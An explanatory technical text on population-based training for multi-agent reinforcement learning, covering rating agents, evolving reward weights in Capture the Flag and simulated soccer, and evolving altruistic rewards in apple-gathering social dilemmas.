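Ratings that are only relative to the population can hide changes in its overall skill. Under Liu and colleagues' update rule, one side gains what the other loses, so the population's average rating stays the same however much better or worse the agents become. Fixed opponents provide an outside reference. Jaderberg and colleagues used Quake's scripted bots and human players for this, but only in evaluation. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates each new agent against a frozen pool whose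 ratings never change. It adds one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating, because an agent that won every game would otherwise have an infinite rating. Ranking first on this scale does not show that an agent would beat the pool's leader head to head.

Fixed opponents are a useful check only while the outer loop does not select on results against them, because otherwise the agents may learn to beat those particular opponents. The opponents also need to be varied. Liu and colleagues held a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five of their training runs. The agent with the highest Elo rating had memory in its policy and a separate discount factor for each part of its reward. Against the three held-out evaluators, it learned faster than a version without the separate discount factors but ended up weaker. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that their training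 population was less diverse than the evaluators.

A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new opponent to beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this in a two-player game with the highest-rated agents from several training methods. Agents trained independently with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, lost to the new opponent more than 90% of the time, whichever side they played on. Their high ratings did not predict these losses because no agent in their population had played the way the new opponent did.

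## Running the two learning loops with population-based training

Once each agent has a rating, the outer loop can replace weak agents with changed copies of strong ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. They designed it for hyperparameters, the settings people normally choose before a training run. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network.

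Researchers usually chose such settings by training many networks side by side with different random settings and keeping the best one, which wastes most of the computation on poor settings. Others trained one network after another and used each result to pick the next settings, which takes many times as long. Population-based training (PBT) takes about as long as a single run, and during training it moves computation towards the promising networks and allows the settings to change. It can adjust the weights in an internal reward in the same way.

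### One cycle of the algorithm

Each member of the population has a neural network, a group of settings and a latest score. It goes repeatedly through a cycle with up to five parts:

1. **Step:** update the network by gradient descent, using the current settings.
2. **Eval:** measure how well the network does at what the designer wants. This score can differ from the quantity that the updates improve, and it doesn't need a gradient.
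3. **Ready:** check whether the member has trained for long enough since its settings last changed. If it hasn't, go back to the first part.
4. **Exploit:** compare the member with others in the population. If it does worse, it copies the network and settings of a better one.
5. **Explore:** make random changes to the copied settings, then resume training.

A member that doesn't copy another skips the last part, so a leading member keeps its settings until another overtakes it. The members can run without waiting for each other, as long as they share a store where each can read the others' scores, networks and settings.

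The details depend on the task. The table compares the reinforcement learning experiments of 2017 with Capture the Flag.

| Part | Experiments of 2017 | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One gradient update | One gradient update from 32 stretches of play, each 100 steps long |
| Eval | Results of the last 10 episodes | Elo rating from training matches |
| Ready | After 1 to 10 million steps | After 1,000 games (4.5 million steps) |
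| Exploit | Copy a randomly chosen agent if it is better by a statistical test, or copy one from the top 20% if in the bottom 20% | Compare with a randomly chosen agent; the weaker one copies the stronger, subject to a threshold of 70% |
| Explore | Multiply every setting by 1.2 or 0.8, or draw new values | Raise or lower each setting by 20%, with a probability of 5% |

Copying the network makes the search over rewards practical because each new reward table starts with an agent that already plays reasonably well. A thousand games may then be enough to see some effect of the new rewards, whereas an agent that started from scratch would still be learning to walk around the map.

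### The two objectives in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote the inner and outer loops as two objectives, joined by a third line:

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E_{ι∼m_p(π), ω∼Ω} E_{a∼π_ι} [ Σ_t γ^t w_p(ρ_{p,t}) ]

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | π) = E_{ι∼m_p(π), ω∼Ω} P(the team of π_p^{w,φ} wins | ω, π_ι^{w,φ})

π_p^{w,φ} = optimise_{π_p}(J_inner, w, φ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | One agent in the population |
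| π_p and π | Agent p's policy, and the policies of the whole population |
| w_p | Agent p's reward table, with one number for each of the 13 events |
| ρ_{p,t} | The event, if any, that the game records for agent p at step t |
| γ | The discount factor, 0.99 |
| φ_p | Agent p's other settings, such as its learning rate |
| ι ∼ m_p(π) | The players in a match, drawn by the matchmaking rule for agent p |
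| ω ∼ Ω | The map and random seeds, drawn from all the possible ones |
| a ∼ π_ι | The actions that those players choose |
| E and P | Expected value and probability |

J_inner is agent p's discounted internal reward over a match, averaged over players, maps and chance. J_outer is the probability that the agent's team wins, averaged in the same way, with ties broken at random. The policy in J_outer, written π_p^{w,φ} in the third line, is the one that reinforcement learning produces from the reward table w and the settings φ.

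The reward table therefore affects J_outer almost entirely through later learning. If an agent's penalty for conceding a capture doubles, its chance of winning a match barely changes until training with the new penalty has altered its behaviour.

Both objectives also depend on the other agents in the population. A reward table that helps an agent win against opponents that never defend may work badly once those opponents learn to defend, so neither loop has a fixed target.

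In practice, PBT only approximates the third line. An agent makes about 1,400 gradient updates in a thousand games, far too few to finish optimising its policy, and its rating reflects everything it and its ancestors have learned so far. If an agent has an excellent policy and a mediocre reward table, others copy both. The outer loop has its own credit assignment problem, because a win may be due to the agent's current reward, an earlier reward, its learning rate or luck, and PBT cannot separate these causes.

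### A toy problem with two half-right rewards

In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues illustrated the method with a problem small enough to work by hand. The true objective is

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

which has its maximum of 1.2 when θ₀ and θ₁ are both zero. There are two workers, and both start at [0.9, 0.9], where Q is −0.42. They can measure Q, but they don't know its formula and cannot follow its gradient. They follow a substitute instead:

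Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²).

The first worker has h = [1, 0], so it improves only θ₀, and the second has h = [0, 1], so it improves only θ₁. If they train alone, the first ends near [0, 0.9] and the second near [0.9, 0], no matter how long they train. Both score 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39.

Now suppose that the weaker worker copies the better one's position every four updates, but each worker keeps its own h. To keep the numbers in the table round, suppose also that four updates halve the coordinate a worker is improving.

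| Stage | First worker | Q | Second worker | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0.9, 0.9] | −0.42 | [0.9, 0.9] | −0.42 |
| After 4 updates | [0.45, 0.9] | 0.19 | [0.9, 0.45] | 0.19 |
| Second copies first (a tie) | [0.45, 0.9] | 0.19 | [0.45, 0.9] | 0.19 |
| After 8 updates | [0.225, 0.9] | 0.34 | [0.45, 0.45] | 0.80 |
| First copies second | [0.45, 0.45] | 0.80 | [0.45, 0.45] | 0.80 |
| After 12 updates | [0.225, 0.45] | 0.95 | [0.45, 0.225] | 0.95 |

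Each worker builds on the other's progress, and together they approach the maximum of 1.2. In the original experiment, copying produced most of the improvement, and small random changes to h added a little more.

The two versions of h resemble partial rewards in a team game. One agent might earn reward mostly for attacking and another mostly for defending, and neither reward alone would teach an agent to do both well. If the second agent copies the first one's policy and then trains on its own reward, it may learn both.

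Capture the Flag is less convenient than the toy problem in two ways. First, a neural network that trains on a new reward can lose skills it learned from an old one, whereas improving θ₁ in the toy problem leaves θ₀ unchanged. Second, agents in Capture the Flag copy the reward table along with the policy. If the toy workers did that, both would have h = [1, 0] after the first copy, and θ₁ would stay at 0.9 unless the explore step made h₁ positive.

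Quake's default points assign zero to captures by opponents. A search that started from those points and changed them only by multiplying by 1.2 or 0.8 could never have penalized these captures, because multiplying zero always gives zero.

### The copying rule

For each agent in Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues periodically picked another at random and compared the two by Elo rating. Their description of what happened next has two plausible readings. They write that if an agent's estimated win probability was "less than 70%", the losing agent copied the better one.

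Taken literally, the rule means that the weaker agent copies the stronger unless the first agent has at least a 70% chance of winning. The weaker agent would then copy even when the two were matched 51–49, but not when the first agent was far ahead. This is strange, although a much weaker agent would still copy the stronger when its turn came to be the first agent.

The other reading is that the stronger agent needs more than a 70% chance of winning, so an agent copies only if its own chance is below 30%. Because each team in the comparison is two copies of one agent, this threshold corresponds to a gap of about 74 Elo points between the agents. In *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, a survey of game-playing programs, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe an agent as copying when it cannot win about 70% of the time, which is closer to the literal reading but doesn't settle which reading is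 correct.

The difference matters for reproducing the method. Under the literal rule, two equally good agents would keep overwriting each other because of noise in their ratings. Requiring a 74-point lead would prevent much of this and let different kinds of agents survive longer, but good rewards would spread more slowly.

### How far the search can move a reward

PBT adjusted 21 settings per agent in Capture the Flag, 13 of which were the reward weights. The others were the learning rate, the strength of the term that encourages varied actions, the weights of two auxiliary prediction and control tasks, and four settings of the agent's memory network, which has a fast part and a slow part. One of these four was the number of steps between updates of the slow part, which PBT replaced with a new random value between 5 and 19 rather than changing it by 20%.

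Each agent had to play at least 1,000 games between explore steps. The following limits come from that minimum and the 450,000 games each agent played.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explore steps per agent | 450,000 / 1,000 | At most about 450 |
| Changes to one reward weight | 450 × 0.05 | About 22 |
| Increases needed to double a weight | 1.2⁴ = 2.07 | 4 |
| Increases needed to multiply a weight by 100 | 1.2²⁶ = 114 | 26 |

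A line of descent could contain more than 450 explore steps if an agent copied another that had just explored. The actual number was probably lower, perhaps much lower, because agents that stay ahead have no better agent to copy. About half of all explore steps would leave the reward table unchanged, since the chance that all 13 weights stay the same is 0.95¹³, or 51%.

So the outer loop can refine a reward table but has little chance of repairing a very bad one. If a weight starts 100 times too small, 22 changes cannot correct it, even if all of them are increases. The search depends heavily on at least one of its 30 starting tables being reasonable.

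Random changes also move the weights when those changes don't affect winning. A 20% increase followed by a 20% decrease leaves 96% of the original value, so a weight with 11 increases and 11 decreases ends up at 64% of its starting value. To double after 22 changes, a weight needs at least 14 increases, which happens by chance about 14% of the time. With 13 weights in the table, we would expect one or two to double in a line of descent even if none of the changes affected winning.

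### What the experiments of 2017 found

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search that used the same number of workers. On 15 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment built on the Quake III engine, PBT raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. It also raised the average from 147% to 181% on four Atari games and from 36% to 39% on six small StarCraft II tasks.

They then tested which parts of the method were responsible, using 20 agents on each of four DeepMind Lab tasks. The agents trained with UNREAL, whose objective was also part of the Capture the Flag agents' objective. The table gives the change in score relative to random search, calculated from the published scores.

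| Task | Adapt settings only | Copy networks only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing objects from memory | −66% | +31% | +25% |
| Water maze | +19% | +24% | +32% |
| Laser tag on a horseshoe-shaped map | −43% | −27% | +13% |
| Finding a goal in a maze | −1% | −10% | +17% |

Only the full method beat random search on every task. Adapting the settings without copying networks did much worse on two of them, probably because an agent whose network was damaged by bad settings had to keep training that network. The published scores for this comparison include no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

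PBT changes settings during training. In a task that required remembering the location of a goal, for example, it gradually increased the number of steps over which the agent learned from its own memory. In another test, the researchers checked whether such changes help or whether PBT simply finds good settings. They trained with PBT's final settings fixed from the start, and this did worse than full PBT.

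The same could be true of rewards. The final table in a run suits an agent that has already learned to play, so it may be a poor reward for a beginner. Training a new agent on that table alone would therefore be an unfair test of an evolved reward. However, the DeepMind Lab experiment didn't vary any reward weights. Of the 2017 experiments, only the Atari ones did, and they adjusted a single weight, on an internal reward that one part of the agent receives for pursuing goals set by another part.

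The Atari experiments also tested different population sizes. These are the changes in score relative to random search with the same number of agents, again calculated from the published averages of three runs.

| Game | 10 agents | 20 agents | 40 agents | 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | −13% | +49% | +41% | +47% |
| Gravitar | +4% | +8% | +12% | +26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | −2% | +8% | +32% | +38% |
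| Enduro | +7% | +18% | +7% | +6% |

With 10 agents, PBT was no better than random search overall, and its results on Amidar varied widely between runs. It beat random search on all four games when the population had 20 or more agents. Jaderberg and colleagues recommended 20 to 40, a range that includes the 30 agents later used in Capture the Flag.

### Greed and loss of diversity

PBT is greedy: it keeps whatever scores best now. Suppose a heavier penalty for conceding captures makes agents too cautious for their first 5,000 games but better than the rest after 20,000. Because PBT can compare agents every 1,000 games, agents with that penalty would probably copy a higher-scoring agent long before the penalty improved their play.

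A longer interval gives slow improvements more time to appear, but it further limits an already small search. If agents in Capture the Flag had to wait 10,000 games after each explore step, each agent could explore at most 45 times, and each reward weight would change about twice in the run.

Copying also reduces diversity. In two of the 2017 experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues traced every agent's ancestry and found that all the final agents descended from one initial agent. When each copy has a single parent, the number of surviving family lines can fall but never rise. Several lines lasted a long time before one took over, so the search had still compared some real alternatives.

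Even without selection, one initial agent would eventually become the ancestor of all the others. If 30 equally good agents copied each other at random, this would take about 840 copies on average, or 28 per agent. If agents copied as often as the waiting period in Capture the Flag allowed, each would play about 28,000 games in that time. Every reward table after the first 6% of training would then be a modified version of the same starting table.

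In a team game, the population also supplies each agent's teammates and opponents, so a less diverse population limits both what agents learn and what the outer loop can choose from. Jaderberg and colleagues listed the outer loop's greedy optimization and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the limitations of their Capture the Flag work.

The simplest remedies are to use more agents, require a clear lead before copying, and occasionally draw a completely new value for a setting. Drawing a new value was one of the two explore methods in the 2017 paper. For a reward table, it would allow jumps that a series of 20% changes cannot make, though most would be harmful.

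Several later variants change the algorithm. PB2 (2020) makes better use of a small population by replacing the random changes with choices based on a statistical model of which settings have helped so far. Two others deal with PBT's greediness more directly. FIRE PBT (2021) divides the population into groups and favours some agents for how fast they are improving as well as for their current score. Multiple-frequency PBT (2025) has groups that copy at different intervals and lets agents move between them, so a slow improvement can survive in a group that copies less often. Measuring the rate of improvement, as FIRE PBT does, would be harder in Capture the Flag than in a one-player task, because an agent's rating can stay the same while the agent and its opponents all get better.

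Another approach is to give agents different roles. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, built on the population methods from Capture the Flag. Yin and colleagues describe main agents that trained to beat all opponents and exploiters that trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or the whole population. AlphaStar's developers periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier network that had learned from human games. An exploiter is useful if it exposes a weakness, even if it would lose to most opponents, so separate roles preserve styles of play that ordinary PBT would eliminate.

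### Signs of a failing run

Logging ratings, copies and reward weights can reveal many of these problems early enough to change the run. This table lists the likely causes, and more than one can apply.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One initial agent is soon the ancestor of nearly all the others | Agents copy too easily, or there are too few of them | Require a larger lead, add agents or divide them into groups |
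| Agents hardly ever copy each other | The required lead is too large, or the ratings are too noisy to show one | Lower the threshold or use more games per rating |
| New copies play much worse than their parents and don't recover | The changes are too large, or the next comparison comes too soon | Make smaller changes or lengthen the interval |
| Reward weights slowly shrink, in a different pattern each run | The changes are random drift, with little selection | Adjust fewer settings at once or measure winning more accurately |
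| Internal reward rises, but results against fixed opponents don't | The reward has stopped leading to wins | Watch the games and compare with older reward tables |

An occasional bad copy is normal. In their 2017 Atari experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues saw scores drop sharply after some explore steps, even late in training. An agent whose score drops this way can recover by copying again.

Drift is harder to recognise from a single run because agents with a recent common ancestor inherit the same accidental changes. If all 30 agents have a low weight for picking up the flag, they may have inherited it from one lucky ancestor rather than evolved it separately. Repeating the whole run from new starting tables is the best way to find out.

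## How rewards and play change during training

A record of reward weights is easier to interpret alongside a record of how the agents played. If a new weight causes a new behaviour, the weight should change first, because it affects behaviour only through later training. But weights and behaviour can also change together because something else, such as stronger opponents, affects both.

### Three weights and three behaviours in Capture the Flag

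Jaderberg and colleagues plotted three of the 13 reward weights over the 450,000 games of training. The agent's weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. The ten weights they did not plot include all three for events that involve the teammate.

The early emphasis on picking up the flag makes sense, because an agent can pick one up long before it can bring one home. Once the agent captures flags regularly, the reward for capturing is probably enough, and a large bonus for picking up the flag might draw the agent away from defending.

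The doubling is harder to interpret because the plotted values are relative magnitudes. Suppose they are shares of the table's total, and a table has 6 on picking up the flag, 1 on the opponents' captures and 3 on everything else. If the 6 falls to 1, the total falls from 10 to 5, and the unchanged penalty's share doubles from 10% to 20%. The agent's priorities shift either way, but only an increase in the penalty itself would suggest that selection favoured a heavier one. Random drift could also double one or two of the 13 weights, so two doublings are weak evidence of selection unless they recur in other runs.

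To measure behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second clips. They described each step of a clip with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the teammate was visible and whether a flag was at its base. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the clips into 32 groups. The researchers did not specify which tactics to look for, but they could recognise many of the groups as familiar tactics. The agents played these games in pairs against two copies of the same scripted bot, so any change in behaviour came from the agents rather than from better opponents.

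The figure that shows the weights also shows how common three of the 32 groups of behaviour were during training. Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear became common early. Following a teammate became very common midway and then mostly disappeared. Defence of the home base returned towards the end, which Jaderberg and colleagues connect with the heavier penalty for the opponents' captures. In their post for DeepMind, they wrote that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. The agents' overall mix of behaviours was closest to that of human players after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

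The evolved rewards alone do not explain why some agents waited in the opponents' base. Waiting there fits a large reward for picking up the flag, since a player already in the base can take the flag as soon as it reappears. But Jaderberg and colleagues saw this behaviour only in agents whose memory network had both a fast and a slow part. Agents without the slow part also had evolved rewards, and they did not wait there.

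Teammate following is harder to explain, because none of the three plotted weights concerns the teammate. The weights that were not plotted may have changed when teammate following did, or the agents may have found a better strategy while their rewards stayed much the same.

Home defence most clearly matches a change in the penalty for losing a flag, but both changes could have the same cause. As the population got better at capturing flags, each agent would have lost more flags to its opponents in training. Reinforcement learning would then favour more defence even if the penalty stayed constant, because agents would incur it more often. Selection might separately favour agents with a heavier penalty. An experiment could test this by copying the population just before the penalty starts to rise, holding the penalty at its old level in one copy, and checking whether home defence still returns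 in that copy.

### How the soccer players trained

Liu and colleagues reported more about how the reward changed in their two-against-two soccer game. Players can accelerate, turn and jump, and they kick by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. Players can't collide with each other, so there are no fouls, and an automatic throw-in returns the ball when it leaves the pitch. The players and ball start each match in random positions. The pitch varied from 20 by 15 metres to 28 by 21 metres during training.

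Each of the 32 agents copied another when its rating implied an expected win rate below 0.47 against that agent, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 Elo points. It could first do so after 2 billion training steps and then had to wait at least 400 million steps between chances. (These steps count frames that the learner drew from a store of past play, so the number of steps actually played was much lower.)

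The copying differed from that in Capture the Flag. An agent took the stronger agent's whole network, but for each setting it had an even chance of keeping its own value. For example, it could keep its own penalty for conceding a goal and take the other agent's weight for scoring one. Each setting then had a 10% chance of changing by 20%. Mixing two agents' settings produces new combinations of weights much faster than the random changes can, as long as the starting population is varied.

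Liu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and measured each version's expected goal difference against their three fixed evaluators.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Network without memory, rewards only for goals, no evolution | Starting point |
| Add evolution | Rapid improvement once copying begins at 2 billion steps |
| Add the two dense rewards | Soon wins against players that act at random |
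| Add memory | Level with the evaluators after 22 billion steps instead of 35 billion |
| Add separate discount factors for each reward | A goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but a lower final level |

Memory helped the part of the agent that estimates future reward, but agents did better against the evaluators when the policy had no memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy with memory may adapt too closely to the other players in its own population. In the tournament between their own training runs, however, memory in the policy brought a small gain.

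### The weights for running and conceding

The reward for running to the ball quickly lost importance relative to the others during training. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early and rose again near the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the agents learning to score first and defend later.

Without a penalty for conceding, a player's rewards can favor a gamble over a safe draw even when the opponents are far more likely to score. Suppose a player can either play safe and be certain of a draw, or try something that leads to a goal for its team 10% of the time and a goal for the opponents 90% of the time. If scoring is worth 1 and conceding 0, ignoring discounting and the dense rewards, the gamble is worth 0.1 and the draw 0, so the player should gamble. The outer loop counts a draw as half a win, so under its scoring the gamble is worth 0.1 and the draw 0.5. With a penalty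 of 1 for conceding, the gamble is worth −0.8, and the player should take the draw.

Early in training, selection may favour a reward with no penalty for conceding because players can do little to prevent a goal, so the penalty may mostly add noise to their learning. A player without the penalty also has more reason to attack, which probably wins matches against opponents who can't yet punish mistakes. Once opponents can score regularly, selection can favour the penalty again.

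Agents that used a single discount factor for all rewards also evolved a higher one over time, so they learned from events further ahead. Liu and colleagues summarise the overall change as a move from short-sighted dense rewards towards the long-term rewards of the game. When each reward had its own discount factor, the horizon shortened for running to the ball and grew for moving the ball to goal, so their description fits the first reward better than the second.

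The dense rewards also kept some influence in trained agents. When Liu and colleagues displayed each agent's predicted future reward during a match, the dense terms made up most of it at the start. Once one team had a clear advantage, the predictions for scoring and conceding dominated.

### From chasing the ball to passing

The players' behaviour changed in a similar way. They first learned to run at the ball as fast as possible, and teammates crowded around it. Later their average speed towards the ball fell, and teammates spent more time at least 5 metres apart. The overall passing rate stayed flat throughout training, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance.

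In these statistics, a pass means that two teammates kicked the ball one after the other, whether or not the first meant to pass. Liu and colleagues therefore set up a test in which passing was clearly a good idea. One player had the ball, both opponents stood in front in the centre of the pitch, and a teammate waited on the left or right. The researchers tested two snapshots of the same agent and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds of 100 episodes for each arrangement.

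| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

Across both sides, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51. These figures are not success rates, because they count events and one episode can contain several. Liu and colleagues write that the earlier snapshot always tried to dribble, wherever the teammate stood, so its 31 passes were probably accidents in which the teammate reached a loose ball. The later snapshot changed its play according to the teammate's position and sometimes received the ball back after passing it. The improvement is large, but it comes from one agent. The game is symmetrical, yet the results differ between left and right, which suggests that individual habits affect the numbers considerably.

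Liu and colleagues also tested what the players' decisions depended on. They replaced one part of a player's observation, such as the teammate's position, with ten plausible alternatives and measured how much the probabilities of its actions changed. The ball's position had a strong effect from early on. The effect of other players' positions levelled off, then grew after about 5 billion steps, as the players began to spread out. From 5 to 20 billion steps, the teammate's position increasingly mattered more than either opponent's. This is better evidence of cooperation than the spacing alone, because players could spread out without paying attention to each other.

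Copying began at 2 billion steps, so an agent had at most eight chances to copy before the 5 billion mark. Each weight had a 10% chance of changing each time, so the average weight had changed less than once in a line of descent. If the reward for running to the ball had already lost much of its importance by then, the main cause must have been selection among the different starting weights. Over 80 billion steps, an agent would have at most about 196 chances to copy, enough for about 20 random changes to each weight, so gradual adjustment could play a larger part later.

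### No run with fixed weights

None of this shows that evolving the reward weights improved play. Every version with dense rewards also evolved their weights, including the versions in the paper's appendices, and the only version without evolution had no dense rewards. Evolution also copied successful networks and adjusted learning rates, which could have improved play, and the dense rewards might have helped just as much at their starting weights. To isolate the effect of evolving the weights, the paper would have needed a population that copied networks and evolved all its other settings but kept the reward weights fixed.

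Liu and colleagues trained agents without memory from three random seeds, which gives some indirect evidence about which settings mattered. They reasoned that an important setting should change in a similar way in each run, while an unimportant one should vary more. They named the learning rate for the part that estimates future reward and the strength of the term that encourages varied actions as consistent, but did not name any of the reward weights.

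Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, trained players in the same soccer game with a fixed, hand-designed reward and without population-based training. They rewarded a player for getting closer to the ball and penalised it for moving away. After its first touch, the player also earned reward when the ball moved towards the opponents' goal. A goal earned about ten times as much reward as the first touch, and each step carried a small penalty. The players trained first alone, then against one opponent, and then in pairs against two players from the previous stage.

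Long passes became more common here and caught up with long interceptions, much as they had under evolved weights. So the rise in long passes in Liu and colleagues' runs is not by itself evidence that the changing reward caused it.

Speed towards the ball, a measure of ball chasing, rose, fell sharply and then climbed steadily for the rest of training, whereas under evolved weights it kept falling after the initial rise. Teammates who spread out more did not pass more. Samtani and colleagues judged the coordination less explicit than in the earlier study.

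The difference in chasing would be expected if the falling weight on running to the ball had an effect. But the two studies also used different learning algorithms and training schedules, and Samtani and colleagues' opponents could not coordinate because they had learned to play alone. Samtani and colleagues trained their players in just under 40 million steps of play, which they put at less than 0.1% of the number needed in the earlier study. The gap is probably smaller, because the earlier study's billions of steps include repeated use of stored play.

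### Is there a common trend from dense to sparse rewards?

Rewards changed in partly similar ways in Capture the Flag and soccer. The rewards for picking up the flag and for running to the ball, which help beginners, both became less important. But the reward for tagging opponents doubled in Capture the Flag, although a tag is also just a step towards winning and happens much more often than a capture, so weight doesn't always shift from frequent events to rare ones. The two games were more alike in that a penalty for the opponents' scoring rose late in training, which fits the idea that defence becomes more valuable as opponents improve.

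Later work has used evolved rewards in other games. In *Learning To Win, Lose And Cooperate Through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszynski, Hofmann and Wang (2021) searched for reward signals that would lead Pong agents to win, lose or cooperate. They did not specify the signals in advance, so their search could start without hand-picked dense rewards to phase out. Petrenko and colleagues' *Sample Factory* (2020) included evolved shaping weights for agents that fight duels in the shooter ViZDoom, and *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2022) applied the idea to players with humanlike bodies. The ViZDoom duels are the better test of whether dense-reward weights generally fall during training, because they have no ball to chase and need different dense rewards. A fall in those weights across several separate runs would be much stronger evidence than another soccer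 result.

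## Evolving rewards when teammates' interests conflict

In Capture the Flag and soccer, teammates win or lose together, so an agent cannot raise its fitness by failing its partner. In many other group tasks, each member has a separate payoff and can gain by making the others worse off. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly and all lose if everyone does. If the outer loop selects agents by individual success in such a game, it spreads rewards that make agents selfish.

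### Selfish rewards in a five-player example

Suppose five players can each spend the day picking apples or cleaning the river that waters the trees. Each cleaner makes ten more apples grow, which all five players share equally, but gives up time in which they could have picked four. The cleaner therefore ends up with two fewer apples, while the other four players gain eight in total.

| Cleaners | Payoff to each cleaner | Payoff to each non-cleaner | Group total |
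|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | – | 30 |

If each agent's internal reward is its own payoff plus w times the sum of the others' payoffs, cleaning changes that reward by 8w − 2. Agents with w above 0.25 therefore learn to clean, and the others learn not to.

If the outer loop draws groups at random and scores each agent by its own payoff, a cleaner scores 2 less on average than a non-cleaner, however common cleaners are. Low values of w therefore spread through the population, and every agent ends up with a payoff of 0 when it could have had 6.

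The outer loop could instead give the same w to all five players and score it by their total payoff. Then w = 0.3 scores 30 and w = 0.2 scores 0, so the altruistic reward spreads.

Matching cleaners with other cleaners also works, even with individual scores. Suppose each partner is of the agent's own type with probability r and is drawn at random otherwise. Cleaning is then favored if 8r is greater than 2, so r must be above 0.25. This is Hamilton's rule from biology, under which altruism spreads if relatedness times the benefit to others exceeds the altruist's own loss. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds relatedness into the reward by adding other agents' rewards to each agent's own, in proportion to how similar their genes are. In one example, two players share three of their four genes, and the inclusive reward turns their prisoner's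 dilemma into a game where cooperating is in each player's own interest.

### Two games with apples

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) compared these ways of structuring selection in two grid-world games. In both games, five players have 1,000 steps to collect apples worth 1 point each, and each player sees only a 15 by 15 window around itself.

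In Cleanup, apples grow in a field away from a body of water that slowly fills with waste. Growth slows as the waste builds up and stops past a critical level. The game starts with no apples and no growth, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the water, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and not at all once an area is bare. Each player is tempted to pick quickly, but the group gets more if everyone holds back.

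Players can also tag each other, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the tagged player. They can use this to punish free riders, but it can also do great damage. If everyone in Harvest picks as fast as possible, the group collects about 400 apples, or 80 per player, so two tags take more from a player than the average harvest.

The harm from selfish play also comes late. At Wang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, an apple lost 500 steps from now counts about 0.007 times as much as one lost now. A player would therefore learn little about overpicking from its own future losses, even if nobody else shared the field.

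### A reward that depends on how the others are doing

Wang and colleagues kept each player's ordinary reward and added an evolved one:

r_i = r_i^E + u_i, with u_i = vᵀσ(Wᵀf_i + b).

Here r_i^E is what player i earns in the game, and u_i is the output of a small neural network with two hidden units. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The input f_i has five numbers, one per player, with the player's own number first. W, b and v together contain 14 adjustable numbers, about as many as a Capture the Flag reward table.

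In the retrospective version, each input is a fading record of what player j has earned:

e_j^t = 0.975·e_j^{t−1} + r_j^{E,t}.

An apple still counts for half after about 27 steps. This matters because a cleaner's work and the resulting apples come at different times, so comparing rewards at a single step would reveal little. The prospective version instead takes each player's own estimate of its future reward as input.

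The policies learn continually from games in 500 parallel arenas, while evolution acts on an agent's fitness only after 4 million agent steps, or 4,000 games. Fitness is a moving average of the agent's returns in which each new game has a weight of 0.001. These returns include apples and tagging penalties but not the evolved reward, so a reward network cannot raise fitness simply by producing larger rewards.

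When a reward weight changes, it goes up or down by 0.1, so it can pass through zero and change sign. The 20% changes in Capture the Flag could never do this. The search can therefore find whether an agent should be rewarded or penalized for another player's success.

### Three ways to structure selection

With individual reward networks, each of the 50 agents has its own, which evolves along with its policy according to that agent's own return. Wang and colleagues tried this with two kinds of matchmaking. Random matchmaking draws five agents regardless of how they behave. Assortative matchmaking ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups those of similar rank. In Cleanup, cooperativeness is measured by how many steps the agent spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, it is measured by how far the agent's return fell below the group's average, so an agent that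 is merely bad at finding apples also looks cooperative.

With shared reward networks, the policies and reward networks form two separate populations. In each game, five different policies share one reward network. Policies are still selected by their individual returns, but reward networks are selected by the total return of all five players.

Wang and colleagues give numbers for the baseline and show the other results as curves, which they describe as follows.

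| Reward network | Matchmaking | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total return of 0 | Total return of 400 |
| None | Assortative | Same as the baseline | Same as the baseline |
| Individual | Random | No better than the baseline | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As good as individual networks with assortative matching | As good as individual networks with assortative matching |

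Matching cooperative agents together did not help without a reward network, probably because reinforcement learning keeps teaching agents to pick apples rather than clean when they are rewarded only for their own apples. Adding a reward network allowed selection to change what motivated the agents, but under random matchmaking the networks evolved to reward selfish behavior, as in the five-player example.

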